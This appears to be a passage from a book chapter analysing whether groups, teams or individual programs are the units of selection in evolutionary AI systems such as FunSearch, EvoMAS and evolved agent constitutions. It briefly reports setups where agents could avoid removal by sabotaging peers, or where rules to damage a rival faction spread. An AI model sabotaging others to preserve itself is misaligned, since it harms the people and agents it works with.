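When an episode ended, the five players returned to the population and the group dissolved. The next group's policies came from one shared pool and its reward network from another. No group had a parent or offspring, yet the reward networks evolved because of their effects on groups, so it is unclear whether the unit of selection is the reward network or the group.

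Reward networks meet all of Lewontin's conditions because they differ, the better ones leave more copies, and the copies are the same apart from small random changes. Groups fail the heredity condition. Each reward network plays in many groups, and any single episode counts for only a thousandth of the network's latest average score. Even if a group has an outstanding episode, no later group descends from it in particular.

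Kin selection theory suggests the same conclusion, and *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula* builds the theory into the rewards of learning agents. Each agent has a genotype, and its reward counts the success of its genes in other agents as well as in itself. In two games based on the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting behaviour followed established principles from biology. In kin selection terms, a reward network that makes five players clean benefits copies of itself, and the group matters only because the copies interact there.

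On the other hand, a reward network's value depends entirely on what the five players do together. One agent's restraint in Harvest is useless if the other four strip the trees. The five stay together for 1,000 steps, and their combined return determines whether the network spreads. David Sloan Wilson's trait-group models treat such temporary groups as a level of selection, even though the groups never reproduce. In the terms introduced earlier, the reward network is the replicator and the group is the interactor, so people who focus on interactors will say that selection acts on groups.

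Much of this disagreement is about words, but the two answers lead to different expectations about what can accumulate over many cycles. If five policies happen to work very well together, the next draw separates them, and nothing in the procedure can preserve the combination. Only improvements that fit into the fourteen numbers, or into a single policy, can last. By the definition used here, the unit of selection is therefore the reward network. The group is the setting in which a cooperative network has an advantage, just as a patch is for slow-growing cells.

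Wang and colleagues instead call the policies the lower-level units and the reward networks the higher-level ones. They concede that this isn't the standard case, because policies keep changing which reward network they are paired with. The bigger difficulty is that a higher-level unit normally contains the lower-level ones, as a mat contains cells, whereas a reward network contains no policies and is itself a part that each player carries. Calling it a higher-level unit confuses the level at which the program measures performance with the thing that it copies. Two of their own comparisons fit better. They liken a reward network to a plasmid, which is a piece of DNA that can pass from one bacterium to another, and to a cultural norm, which can spread without the particular people who follow it doing well.

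### Shared rules for language models

More recent work replaces the reward network with written rules. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) evolved a "constitution", a prioritized list of rules, for six agents that all ran the same language model. The agents spent 40 turns on a small grid gathering materials for two building projects. Every ten turns, the program removed the agent that had contributed least, so an agent could save itself by sabotaging another.

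The score for the whole society was 0.5 times productivity plus 0.3 times the share of agents that survived, minus 0.2 times the frequency of conflict. Over 30 rounds, a language model proposed changes to constitutions, mostly to those that had scored well. The best constitution averaged 0.556. Since only two of the six agents could survive, the highest possible score was 0.6. Rules that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote knowing the objective scored 0.332.

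The evolved rules' advantage came entirely from productivity, which was 91%, compared with 30% under the helpful, harmless and honest rules. One important evolved rule was to deposit materials as soon as an agent had them. Communication also fell from 62% of actions to 1%. The evolved rules scored 0.577 in the search and only slightly less when Kumar and colleagues ran them again, so little of their success was luck.

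The group is a stronger candidate for the unit of selection here than in the apple games, for two reasons. First, competition inside the society has no evolutionary consequences, because agents that survive the removals leave no copies. In the apple games, a policy that exploited its partners could spread. Second, all the agents run one unchanging model, so the constitution is the only thing about a society that varies and is passed on. Selecting a constitution therefore differs little from selecting a whole society, and one can trace a new society to the earlier ones whose rules it modifies.

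The constitution in that experiment still came from outside the group. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares evolved constitutions with ones that the agents debate and vote on. Both start from a blank page. Voting lets the group take over the scaffold's job of choosing a constitution, but an outside program still assembles the group and runs the vote.

A motive that all members of a group share may not benefit anyone outside it. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), two factions of agents each have their own constitution, and a search improves each constitution in turn against the other's latest version. The experimenters can score a faction on its own result or on its lead over the other faction. They can also score one of the two factions only on how badly its opponent does. Under the last two scores, rules that make members work together to damage the other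 faction can spread as readily as rules that make them productive.

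## Program search that wipes and reseeds its weaker islands

The search for better constitutions used a language model to rewrite rules that had scored well. Researchers use the same loop on a much larger scale to find computer programs. A language model reads one or more existing programs and writes an altered version. An evaluator, itself an ordinary program, runs and scores the new version, and high-scoring versions become examples for writing later ones. The language model never changes, so all the progress is in the stored programs.

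FunSearch, an influential early system of this kind, was presented by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues in 2023 in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They used it on several problems, including the search for large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. FunSearch evolved a short function that decides the order in which to try the points, and scored each version by the size of the cap set it produced. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

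### Ten islands and a four-hour reset

FunSearch keeps its programs in ten separate populations, called islands, and runs them as follows:

1. Every island starts with a copy of the same simple program.
2. For each request to the language model, the system picks an island at random and draws two programs from it as examples. If the model's new programs run correctly, they go into the same island.
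3. Every four hours, the system ranks the islands by the score of their best program and deletes everything in the bottom five.
4. For each emptied island, the system picks one of the five survivors at random and copies in that survivor's best program. The published pseudocode calls this program the "founder".

Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare each island to an experiment, which can get stuck when most of its programs are hard to alter or combine into better ones. Wiping a stuck experiment makes room for another with a more promising start, and experiments that are going well run for longer.

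Islands can easily get stuck because selection within them strongly favors high scores. FunSearch groups programs with identical test results and draws a group with probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score and *T* is never above 0.1. A lead of one point makes a group at least 22,000 times as likely to be drawn, so the descendants of an early leader can soon make up most of the programs shown to the model.

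A clock triggers the resets, so the amount of evolution in each cycle depends on the hardware. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates that repeating one experiment, with about two million programs, would take two days on 15 graphics processors and five servers. That is enough time for about a dozen resets, with roughly 17,000 new programs per island between one reset and the next.

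### What later systems kept

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, evolves whole files of code instead of single functions. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues write only that the system's database draws on island models and on MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that they give no further details, so it is unclear whether AlphaEvolve wipes islands.

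OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, relies on migration between its islands. It periodically copies top-scoring programs from one island to another, as *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes. Many other systems do the same. The default in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) is five islands, with migration every 25 rounds. Under migration alone, programs still have descendants, but no island dies or founds another, so there can be no selection among islands.

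A few systems, such as *ConceptSearch* (2024), kept scheduled resets. *ConceptSearch* resets its five islands twice per task. More recent systems tend to reset an island only when it has stopped improving. In *Evo-B&B* (2026), a stagnant island keeps its best program and receives the best program overall, plus two from other islands. *TIDE* (2026) builds an island's new seed by fusing existing programs. *Evolving Towards Better Codes* (2026) is closer to FunSearch, because it starts a new island from one archived program after six generations without a better score. *FunFuzz* (2026) removes only the worst 30% of programs from its weak islands.

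FunSearch compares each island with the others, but a stagnation rule compares it with its own past, so the rule can reset the leading island and spare a poor one that is still improving. If the founders of a new population come from several islands, that population also has more than one parent island. These changes may well improve the search, but they make it less like selective breeding of islands.

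### Do islands and resets help?

The FunSearch experiments never vary the four-hour interval between resets, but they include a single-island version, which removes both the islands and the resets. On a problem related to cap sets, FunSearch found the largest possible set in two of five runs, and the single-island version found it in none. If the two versions were equally good, both successes would come from FunSearch about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence, although FunSearch's sets were also larger on average.

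Later comparisons are mixed. Vlaskin and Altmann (2026), in *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks*, used ten islands for the first 200 programs and then merged them. A version without islands scored lower, but they ran each only once. In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), merging the islands into one pool hurt results more than any other change tested. Moving programs between islands at fixed intervals also worked less well than waiting until an island had stopped improving. But too much isolation can also hurt. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) reports the worst results when each request to the model included programs from only one island, as in FunSearch, and the best when half of the requests mixed programs from different islands.

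The largest test, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to islands. It compared 30 search methods on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The baseline always altered the best program found so far. Complete OpenEvolve-style methods had an estimated 3% chance of beating it on most of the 12 combinations, the lowest of all. This result doesn't isolate the effect of islands, because those methods also added MAP-Elites and extra example programs. Each run also produced only 160 to 1,600 programs, so islands might still help in searches as long as FunSearch's.

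Gupta and colleagues also provide indirect evidence on when to wipe. They measured how well a run's best score partway through predicted its final score. After a tenth of the run, the rank correlation ranged from 0 to 0.47 across the 12 combinations. By halfway, it was above 0.7 in all but one. A very early wipe could therefore remove islands almost at random.

They then used recorded runs to simulate culling. The best schedule started 12 runs and cut them to five, two and one after a quarter, half and three quarters of the full run length. It averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.54% when the same budget was used for five complete runs. The timing of the cull mattered little. A single cull to two survivors averaged 85.40% after a quarter of the run and 85.32% after half. But the stopped runs were never reseeded, so these results are about when to abandon a search and don't show how often to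 restart one from a better program.

### Islands compared with patches

FunSearch's cycle has much in common with the patch model, in which cells grow in separate patches until a fixed dispersal time.

| | Patch model | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 64 patches | 10 islands |
| How members multiply | Cells divide | A language model writes altered versions |
| Length of a cycle | Fixed dispersal time | Four hours |
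| Groups that end each cycle | All | The worse half |
| Measure of success | Number of living cells | Score of the best program |
| Founder | One cell, drawn at random | One program, the parent's best |

Islands meet Lewontin's conditions. They differ in their best scores, and a surviving island founds one new island on average, while a wiped island founds none. Each new island has a single parent and starts with its parent's best score. The top-ranked island is no more likely to become a parent than the fifth-ranked one, because the system chooses among the survivors at random.

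The choice of founder is an important difference. A cell drawn at random is usually typical of its patch, but a new island is founded by the best program in its parent island, which is by definition exceptional. The parent island's other programs, good or bad, have no effect on what the new island inherits.

A patch can be full at one moment and nearly empty later, but an island's best score never falls between resets, because FunSearch doesn't delete programs until it wipes the whole island. A long cycle therefore can't lower a good island's best score, though a short one can eliminate an island that improves slowly but would eventually have taken the lead.

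A program spreads within an island because it scores well, and a high score also saves the island from being wiped. This differs from the patches, where fast-growing cells harm their patch as they spread if dispersal comes late. The closest case to a conflict among programs is one that scores well but is hard to improve. It crowds out more promising programs, and its island may then fall behind and be wiped. Wiping islands can therefore favour programs with better descendants, which is close to the purpose Romera-Paredes and colleagues give for it.

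### What scoring by the best member rewards

Suppose one island has a program that scores 95 and nine that score 20, while another has ten programs that all score 90. If only one island can survive, FunSearch keeps the first, although its average score is 27.5 and the other's is 90. Only the score of an island's best program affects whether the island survives.

Ranking islands by their average score would reverse the result, but it still wouldn't reward programs for working together, because each program would score the same in any island. To reward that, the evaluator would have to score each island's joint output. For example, it could run every program in an island on each test problem, keep the best answer to each, and average those answers' scores.

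Suppose there are two test problems. One island has two specialist programs, each scoring 100 on a different problem and 0 on the other. Another island has two generalists that each score 70 on both. The generalists' island ranks higher, 70 to 50, whether the ranking uses the best program or the average. Under the joint score, the specialists' island ranks higher, 100 to 70. FunSearch already records each program's score on every test input, so the joint score would be easy to compute.

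Besides changing the score, the system would have to copy both specialists to the next island. If it copied only one, that island would start with a joint score of 50, and the winning combination would be lost.

FunSearch lets programs help one another in one limited way, by showing the language model two at a time. An island whose programs have complementary ideas may then produce a higher-scoring best program. But a reset passes on only that program, so the productive pairing can't be inherited. Islands are therefore units of selection only in a weak sense. They have parents and offspring, but whether an island survives depends on the score of its best program, which would be the same in any other island.

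### From programs to agents

The members of these islands are programs, not agents. A typical FunSearch program is a function of up to 10 or 20 lines that takes no actions towards a goal and never interacts with the others in its island. Some newer systems use agents outside the population. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, for example, a coding agent edits the stored programs.

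The case still matters for agent teams because an operator could easily adopt the same rule. Ranking teams by their best member seems natural when several agents attempt the same problem and only the best answer is used. The rule is riskier for teams than for programs because an agent's result can depend on its teammates.

In the bug-fixing example, a lone claim-jumper fixes 15 bugs, while each member of an all-careful team fixes 10. Ranking teams by their best agent therefore favours the claim-jumper's team, even though that team fixes fewer bugs in total. If the operator copies whole configurations, teams with one claim-jumper replace the others.

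If the operator instead fills each new team with copies of the winning team's best agent, each team will have four claim-jumpers that fix only 6 bugs each. A program would have kept its score when copied to a new island, but the claim-jumper's score of 15 bugs depended on having three careful teammates. A team of its copies would lose the next ranking to any remaining careful team.

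## EvoMAS: copying and varying whole team designs

A reset in FunSearch loses any productive pairing of programs, but an operator who copies the description of a whole team can keep such combinations. The system in *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this. Each configuration in its pool is a text file that includes the team's topology, meaning which agents pass their output to which others. A separate program reads the file and runs the team, so EvoMAS can redesign a team by editing this file.

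### How a design changes during a task

EvoMAS begins with a small pool of team designs from earlier research and works through tasks one at a time. A language model called the meta-model does most of the designing. For each task, the system goes through the following steps:

1. Selecting. The meta-model picks several designs from the pool, looking for ones that suit the task and have different strengths, and adapts them to it.
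2. Scoring. Each team attempts the task. Another model, acting as a judge, rates the team's result and its record of work out of 100. The program then subtracts a penalty for the tokens (units of text) and time the team used.
3. Varying. The program makes a new design, usually three times in a row. Four times in five it uses mutation, in which the meta-model reads the record of the best team so far, looks for the main cause of failure and changes one type of component: prompts, models, tools or topology. Otherwise it uses crossover on the two best designs. The new design keeps one parent's entire topology, and the meta-model fills each position with an agent from either parent or a blend of the two. Each new team attempts the same task and joins the candidates.
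4. Adding. The highest-scoring candidate provides the answer and can enter the pool.
5. Consolidating. The meta-model summarises which changes helped. When it alters designs for later tasks, it sees up to three summaries from similar tasks.

One of the paper's examples starts with Majority Vote, a design in which six identical agents answer a question and a seventh combines their answers. The agents must find the one true statement among five complicated logical expressions. Five of the six make the same mistake with brackets when they translate the expressions into code. The seventh runs the expressions itself instead of following the majority, and finds the right answer. From this record, the meta-model concludes that the checking was more useful than the extra votes. It replaces the six workers with two solvers, gives them different randomness settings so that they are less likely to share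 an error, and adds an agent that only verifies.

The new three-agent design can then become a parent. In a later example, EvoMAS crosses it with a seven-agent descendant of a debate design. In that descendant, three agents answer, three respond to them and a moderator decides. The offspring keeps the debate's topology but has a solver's prompt in one of the first three positions.

The meta-model is instructed not to add or remove agents when it mutates a design, yet Majority Vote goes from seven agents to three, and Hu and colleagues report that designs typically lose about 70% of their agents in three steps. The meta-model may remove agents when it adapts a stored design to a new task, but this isn't clear from the paper.

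### Gains and costs

Hu and colleagues tested EvoMAS on reasoning puzzles (BBEH), office tasks that require tools (WorkBench) and real faults in software projects (SWE-Bench Lite and Verified). They compared it with single agents, human-designed teams and other automatic methods, including EvoAgent (Yuan, 2025), which turns one agent into several.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The first three columns give each method's best result with any of three language models, while EvoMAS could choose a different model for each agent.

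| Benchmark | Single agent | Best human-designed team | EvoAgent | EvoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 37.8 | 46.2 | 48.2 | 58.7 |
| WorkBench | 40.1 | 39.3 | 41.8 | 48.9 |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 40.8 | 46.1 | 43.6 | 52.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 56.4 | 44.3 | 53.3 | 63.8 |

Mixing models gave EvoMAS an advantage on three of the four benchmarks, but EvoMAS also did well without mixing. When both methods had to use the same single model, EvoMAS beat EvoAgent in 11 of 12 comparisons. These comparisons still don't isolate the effect of breeding teams instead of agents, because EvoMAS can also change tools and topology.

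On SWE-Bench Verified, EvoMAS used about 29 million tokens per task, compared with 2.3 million for a single agent. To check whether the extra computing explained the gains, Hu and colleagues let other methods use similar numbers of tokens. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an agent that kept trying until it had used 29 million tokens solved 33.6% of tasks, no more than in a single run. Choosing the best of ten separate runs used 40 million tokens and solved 37.8%, while EvoMAS solved 42.7%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, EvoMAS's reported lead is 79.1% to 71.4%, though an appendix gives EvoMAS only 72.2% in what looks like the same set-up.

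Much of the performance comes from the human designs in the starting pool. On a sample of 460 BBEH puzzles, the best of these designs solved 42.9% without evolution. EvoMAS raised this to 49.1% with three rounds of variation per task and to 47.6% with five. When the pool started empty, five rounds reached only 33.5%.

### The same rule in strong and weak teams

Copying a whole configuration is worthwhile only if the value of its parts depends on how they fit together. Brookes, Voskanyan and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *Evolving Excellence* for evolving an agent's prompts, tool descriptions and settings jointly. The clearest evidence for teams comes from *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, in which Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) varied a team's members and its organisation separately. They call the combination of members and organisation "social scaffolding", a term taken from developmental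 psychology and unrelated to ecological scaffolding.

The simplest comparison involved no evolution. Teams of four agents answered questions by searching the web, with three agents running on a weaker model and one on a stronger model. The team solved 48.3% of the questions when the stronger model did the searching, 28.3% when it did the planning and 25.0% when it wrote the final answer. All three teams contained the same models, so the difference came from which role the stronger model had.

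A combination of models can also do worse than any of them alone. Hwang and colleagues replaced the weak model with a much weaker one, again leaving the searching to the strong model. This team solved 3.3% of the questions, while the very weak model alone solved 16.7% and the strong model alone 51.7%. The very weak model was the planner in charge, and in about half the sessions it never submitted an answer.

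In the main experiment, teams trained on batches of tasks. After each batch, the agents updated their own instructions or memories, and the team could revise its roles and rules. The program undid a team's revisions if they clearly lowered its score on 20 separate problems. Hwang and colleagues compared teams of only weak agents, teams of only strong agents, and teams with a strong agent in the most important role. They also compared four kinds of organisation:

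- None: agents kept no notes on one another, and every proposed change to the team went ahead to the test.
- Collaboration: agents shared information freely and reviewed one another's proposals.
- Conformity: the leader alone decided on changes, and the others had no means of objecting.
- Competition: agents shared little and saw how their scores compared, and the top scorer became the next leader.

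The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved on LoCoBench, a test of work on large software projects, when they used one of three methods to improve themselves.

| Organisation | All weak | One role strong | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.9 | 80.5 | 63.0 |
| None | 43.4 | 81.1 | 58.6 |
| Collaboration | 59.3 | 84.8 | 72.4 |
| Conformity | 54.2 | 83.2 | 64.0 |
| Competition | 22.6 | 86.5 | 70.0 |

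Competition raised the all-strong team's score by 7 points and the mixed team's by 6, but lowered the all-weak team's by 30. A breeder who judged the competition rule by its average effect would discard it for losing about 6 points, even though it helped two of the three teams. Copying whole configurations avoids this mistake because it keeps the rule with the teams it suits.

The best organisation also depended on how the agents learned. With a second learning method, conformity was best for the all-strong team (87.2%) and collaboration was best for the other two teams.

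The contrast between strong and weak teams is less certain than the table suggests, because Hwang and colleagues trained only one team under each condition. The all-weak team collapsed after the lead passed from the planner to an agent that read files. That agent had succeeded on 10 of its 19 tasks (53%), and the runner-up on 10 of 20 (50%). The all-strong team never changed its leader. The second learning method gave a similar contrast, but with the third, competition lowered the all-weak team's score by only 3 points. With models from another company, Mistral, competition also hurt the all-strong team, whose score fell from 55.2% to 33.0%. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that a rule's value depends on the team better than it supports any particular advice about competition.

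None of this was selection among teams, since each condition had a single team that kept revising itself. But it shows what a breeder could lose by taking teams apart. Crossover in EvoMAS carries this risk, because an agent that works well under one leader may fail under another. EvoMAS has protections that the mixed robot teams lacked. It keeps one parent's topology whole, and it keeps both parents among the candidates, so if crossover spoils a good combination, the intact version can still win the task. Crossover is also fairly rare. At the stated odds, about half of all three-step runs don't use it.

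### Do better designs leave more descendants?

EvoMAS treats the team as a unit in most respects. Membership stays fixed during an attempt, no agent can copy itself, the score is for the whole team, and mutation starts from a complete design. The remaining questions are whether success leads to more descendants and whether those descendants resemble their parents.

Selection within a single task is very strict. The best design so far is a parent of every new one, the second-best is a parent only in crossover, and the rest have no descendants. But the score is noisy, because each team makes only one attempt at one task. Suppose one design solves 50% of similar tasks and another solves 40%, and that their successes are independent. On a given task, there is a 30% chance that only the better design succeeds and a 20% chance that only the worse one does. So when only one of them succeeds, it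 is the worse design two times in five.

It is much harder to tell what happens from one task to the next. Hu and colleagues don't report how often the meta-model picked each stored design, so readers can't check whether it picked high-scoring designs more often. The meta-model is given the designs' results on similar tasks, but its choices also depend on relevance and variety, and the paper gives no formula for weighing these factors.

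Selection can still occur when designs are chosen by relevance. Suppose one design is excellent at repairing software and another is fairly good at puzzles. If 80 of the next 100 tasks are puzzles, the second may leave four times as many descendants despite its lower scores. Organisms suited to a common habitat can have the same advantage over those suited to a rare one. Among designs suited to the same kind of task, there is selection if the better ones leave more descendants, but not if the meta-model matches only the labels.

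The paper is also unclear about which designs enter the pool. Its formula adds the winning design after every task, which would add 500 designs over the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, but the pool grew only from 3 designs to 22. Over the 460 puzzles, it grew from 3 to 34. Some filter must have kept out more than 90% of the winners. Elsewhere the paper mentions adding "high-reward configurations", which suggests a minimum score, but a filter that removed near-duplicates would also explain the slow growth. The paper describes no step that removes designs from the pool, so an unsuccessful design can stay there indefinitely without being used.

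### Do descendants resemble their parents?

A single mutation can leave most of a design unchanged or rewrite every agent's prompt. After three steps, the prompts have little in common with those of any design in the pool. Hu and colleagues describe a typical run that turns a debate among 19 agents with 78 connections into a team of four with five connections. They call the result "architecturally unrecognizable from its ancestor" and present this as a strength of the method.

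These changes weaken heredity, especially because different ancestors change in the same direction. The human designs have between 7 and 19 agents, but their descendants usually have 3 to 5, often including one that checks the others' work. If a debate and a vote both turn into a small team of solvers and a verifier, we can infer little about a team from its parent. Hu and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the meta-model, which identifies agents that contribute nothing. The penalty for tokens and time also favors smaller teams, since it can take up to about 30 points from a team that uses a lot of them.

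Descendants could still inherit their parents' success without looking like them. One experiment offers indirect evidence. Hu and colleagues took designs that had evolved on one kind of BBEH puzzle and ran them unchanged on the sample of all 23 kinds. Designs from nine kinds of puzzle solved between 37.4% and 44.1% of the sample. The best scored close to 90% of what EvoMAS reached by evolving designs on the sample itself. But only two of the nine beat the best human design in the starting pool, which solved 42.9% without any evolution. Most of what a design gains on one kind of puzzle therefore seems to be of little use on the others. Retrieval by relevance may strengthen heredity here, because it gives a stored design tasks like the one it succeeded on.

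Another experiment measured how much EvoMAS benefits from carrying information over between tasks. It solved 40.4% of the same sample when it added no designs to the pool and kept no summaries of past changes. Adding designs raised this to 42.6%, keeping summaries raised it to 43.7%, and doing both raised it to 49.1%. Adding designs therefore helped more when EvoMAS also kept summaries.

The summaries complicate the picture, because they don't belong to any one line of descent. A lesson learned from changing one team can guide changes to a team with entirely different ancestors. Some of the improvement in EvoMAS thus accumulates outside the team designs, and selection among designs can't account for it. The meta-model's directed changes could also improve every design it picks, good or bad, in which case scores would rise even without selection. (Whether such changes are compatible with Darwinian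 selection is a separate question, which the chapter on teams bred by people takes up.)

A control like the one in the bacterial colour experiment would separate these effects. One version of EvoMAS would run as usual, and the other would choose parents and additions to the pool at random from the candidates, with the same meta-model, summaries and number of attempts. If the usual version did better on later tasks, selection among whole designs would explain the difference. Hu and colleagues didn't run this comparison. On present evidence, EvoMAS selects among team designs within a single task, for about three generations, but nobody has shown that this selection continues from one task to the next.

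## Two systems in which groups change but are not bred

EvoMAS gives its best team designs more descendants than the rest, at least within a single task. Two other systems from 2026, Group-Evolving Agents and Evolving Agent Teams, change their groups over many rounds and get good results, but neither breeds whole groups, despite what their names suggest. Group-Evolving Agents ranks and stores its agents individually, and Evolving Agent Teams has only one team at any moment.

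### Agents that learn from a partner's records

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that supplies its tools, prompts and way of working. Since the agent can write code, it can also rewrite that program. In an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new agent is a revised version of one parent and learns only from that parent's records. A useful tool invented in one line of agents therefore doesn't reach the others. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, let agents learn from one another as well. Their system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

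1. Ranking. The program multiplies each agent's success rate by the square root of its novelty.
2. Grouping. The *K* agents with the highest results become the parent group. In the experiments, *K* was 2.
3. Pooling. The program collects each parent's records: the changes made to its code so far, its attempt at a task it failed, and the log and outcome of that attempt. Every parent receives the records of the whole group.
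4. Revising. For each parent, a language model studies the pooled records and suggests improvements. The parent's code, with the resulting changes, becomes one new agent.
5. Archiving. The program tests each new agent separately and adds it to the archive if it works.

An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most like it, where the distance between two agents is 0 if they solve exactly the same tasks and 1 if they have no solved task in common. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.5 × √0.09 = 0.15, so it ranks above one that solves 60% and has a novelty of 0.04, which scores 0.6 × √0.04 = 0.12. Novelty falls as similar agents join the archive, so an agent's own offspring can push it out of the parent group.

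Weng and colleagues compared this method with a baseline modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each method produced 60 agents for SWE-bench Verified and 40 for Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Group-Evolving Agents needed half as many rounds, because each round produced two agents. Its best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the baseline, and 88.3% of Polyglot, compared with 68.3%. (The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.)

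The size of the lead on SWE-bench Verified is uncertain. Weng and colleagues report one result per method, and the two results may come from different sets of tasks. A score of 71.0% is 355 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 500 rounds to 56.7%. That figure matches 34 of the 60 tasks used to screen agents.

Other results give more direct evidence that sharing helped. Of the nine tools that drove the improvements, the best agent had eight and the baseline's best agent had five. The baseline had also produced the tools its best agent lacked, but in other lines of descent. In another test, Weng and colleagues broke an agent's code and paired the agent with a working one. Over five trials, repairs took 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 when a broken agent worked alone. They also count 17 earlier agents that contributed to their best agent, compared with 9 for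 the baseline's. This is weaker evidence, because giving every new agent two sets of records tends to raise the count automatically.

### A unit of learning

Weng and colleagues call the group "the fundamental unit of evolution", but they question why the evolution of AI agents should follow biology, since agents can share logs, tools and skills directly. They use "unit" to mean the set of agents whose experience goes into a round of revision. The name fits in that sense, because a new agent can't be explained by its own parent alone. The same parent with a different partner would have received different records and probably changed differently.

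That makes the group a unit of learning but not a unit of selection. The program ranks agents before it forms a group, and it ignores how well they suit each other. Two agents that solve exactly the same tasks can both rank highest, although either might learn more from a lower-ranked agent. The partners never work on a task together, so they have no joint result to score and aren't an agent team in the sense used here.

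Each time a group forms, it produces one new group of the same size, however well its members perform. The new agents then enter the archive separately and become partners again only if both reach the top of the ranking. As with the randomly regrouped robots, the procedure has no way to pass on a pairing that works unusually well.

Single agents, however, do meet Lewontin's conditions. They differ, the top-ranked ones become parents, sometimes repeatedly, and each new agent starts from its parent's code. Selection therefore acts on agents, and pooling lets useful ideas pass from one line of descent to another. Bacteria similarly take up genes from their neighbours, but this doesn't make a group of neighbours a unit of selection.

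Selection on individual agents favours different traits from selection on pairs. An agent that keeps unusually clear records gets no credit for improving its partner's offspring, which will compete with its own for a place in the next group. The habit could still spread, but only because the records also help the agent's own offspring. To breed pairs, the program would have to score and copy each pair as a whole.

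### One team after another

Evolving Agent Teams does have real teams, whose members work together on one task. The supervising agent reviews and redesigns the team whenever a run finishes and at fixed intervals. The files stay in place throughout, including the code, a document of lessons learned, each team's reports, and the supervisor's reasons for every redesign.

Cao and colleagues describe in detail how the system wrote a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The kernel performs MLA decode, a step the language model DeepSeek-V3 uses when generating text. They compared it with FlashInfer, a kernel written by experts. A kernel can come close to FlashInfer's speed only if it uses WGMMA, a set of matrix instructions that are fast but difficult to use.

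The first team was a single agent, which went back to ordinary, slower code when the WGMMA instructions proved difficult. The supervisor decided that the agent needed outside discipline and added a "Disciplinarian", which blocked any change that abandoned WGMMA and allowed only one change at a time. The new team produced the first correct WGMMA kernel, but the speed fell from 0.15 to 0.065 times FlashInfer's. The supervisor kept the new approach anyway.

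Teams 3, 4 and 5 tried to use WGMMA for another part of the calculation and failed for the same reason. For team 6, the supervisor assigned one agent to debug that problem and barred it from changing the main kernel. The supervisor assigned a second agent to improve the rest of the kernel and barred it from working on the problem. The first agent also failed, but the second raised the speed from 0.34 to 0.49.

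Team 4 had recommended a way around the problem, but it did so in its own report instead of the shared lessons, and the next three teams ignored it. The supervisor therefore gave team 8 a "Knowledge Integrator" to combine all the earlier findings into a plan, which every later team had to read. The speed barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.51, but the recommended method passed its first test. Team 9 built the method into the kernel, and a single agent then made the kernel 32% faster.

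With equal budgets, Evolving Agent Teams reached 0.74 of the expert kernel's speed, and a single Claude Code agent reached 0.51. With a larger budget, the system's kernel was about 1.2 times as fast on average as FlashInfer in production use, and faster on 36 of 47 workloads. That comparison includes some FlashInfer planning time. Without it, the system's kernel reached 0.96 of FlashInfer's speed.

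Cao and colleagues ran each main setting only twice and report the better run, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They report both runs in a comparison with two systems built to write kernels, each with a budget of $800. Evolving Agent Teams reached 0.72 and 0.69, and the best run by either competitor reached 0.60.

It is harder to tell how much the redesigns contributed. A team with four fixed roles reached 0.31 in a single run, although the paper's introduction gives 55%. That team lost much of its time to one bug. Its hardware researcher knew which memory layout the fast instructions need, but its implementer had written a different one, and no agent checked the code against the requirement. A supervisor could have noticed this and changed the roles. On a kernel for an AMD chip, Evolving Agent Teams reached 2.13 times the baseline speed for $300, compared with 1.65 for a single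 agent. But the team gained little over the single agent when both started from software that was already well optimised, reaching 1.056 times that software's speed for $200, compared with 1.047.

### The same team or its offspring?

Evolving Agent Teams produces a long series of teams, each building on the one before, but it has no population or crossover. The series could be a line of descent or one team that keeps changing.

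*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) asks how people and AI systems might form a new kind of evolutionary individual. One route Rainey considers begins with AI systems that influence human evolution but don't reproduce, a condition he calls "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update a language model, and each version keeps improvements from the last, so changes accumulate although the model has no offspring. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance and calls it non-Darwinian.

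Each redesigned team could reasonably be called an offspring. The old team's run has ended, the new one may have different roles and a different number of agents, and it is clear which team came from which. Godfrey-Smith's permissive standard for reproduction requires little more than that. But the new team also takes over the old one's kernel, notes and unsolved problems, which suggests that it may be the same team reorganized. A football club likewise remains the same club when it replaces its manager and most of its players between seasons.

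There is no selection among teams under either description. If the series is one team that keeps changing, nothing reproduces. If each team is the offspring of the last, every team has exactly one offspring, so there is no differential reproduction. The team with the Disciplinarian was less than half as fast as its predecessor, but it still had one successor, as a much faster team would have.

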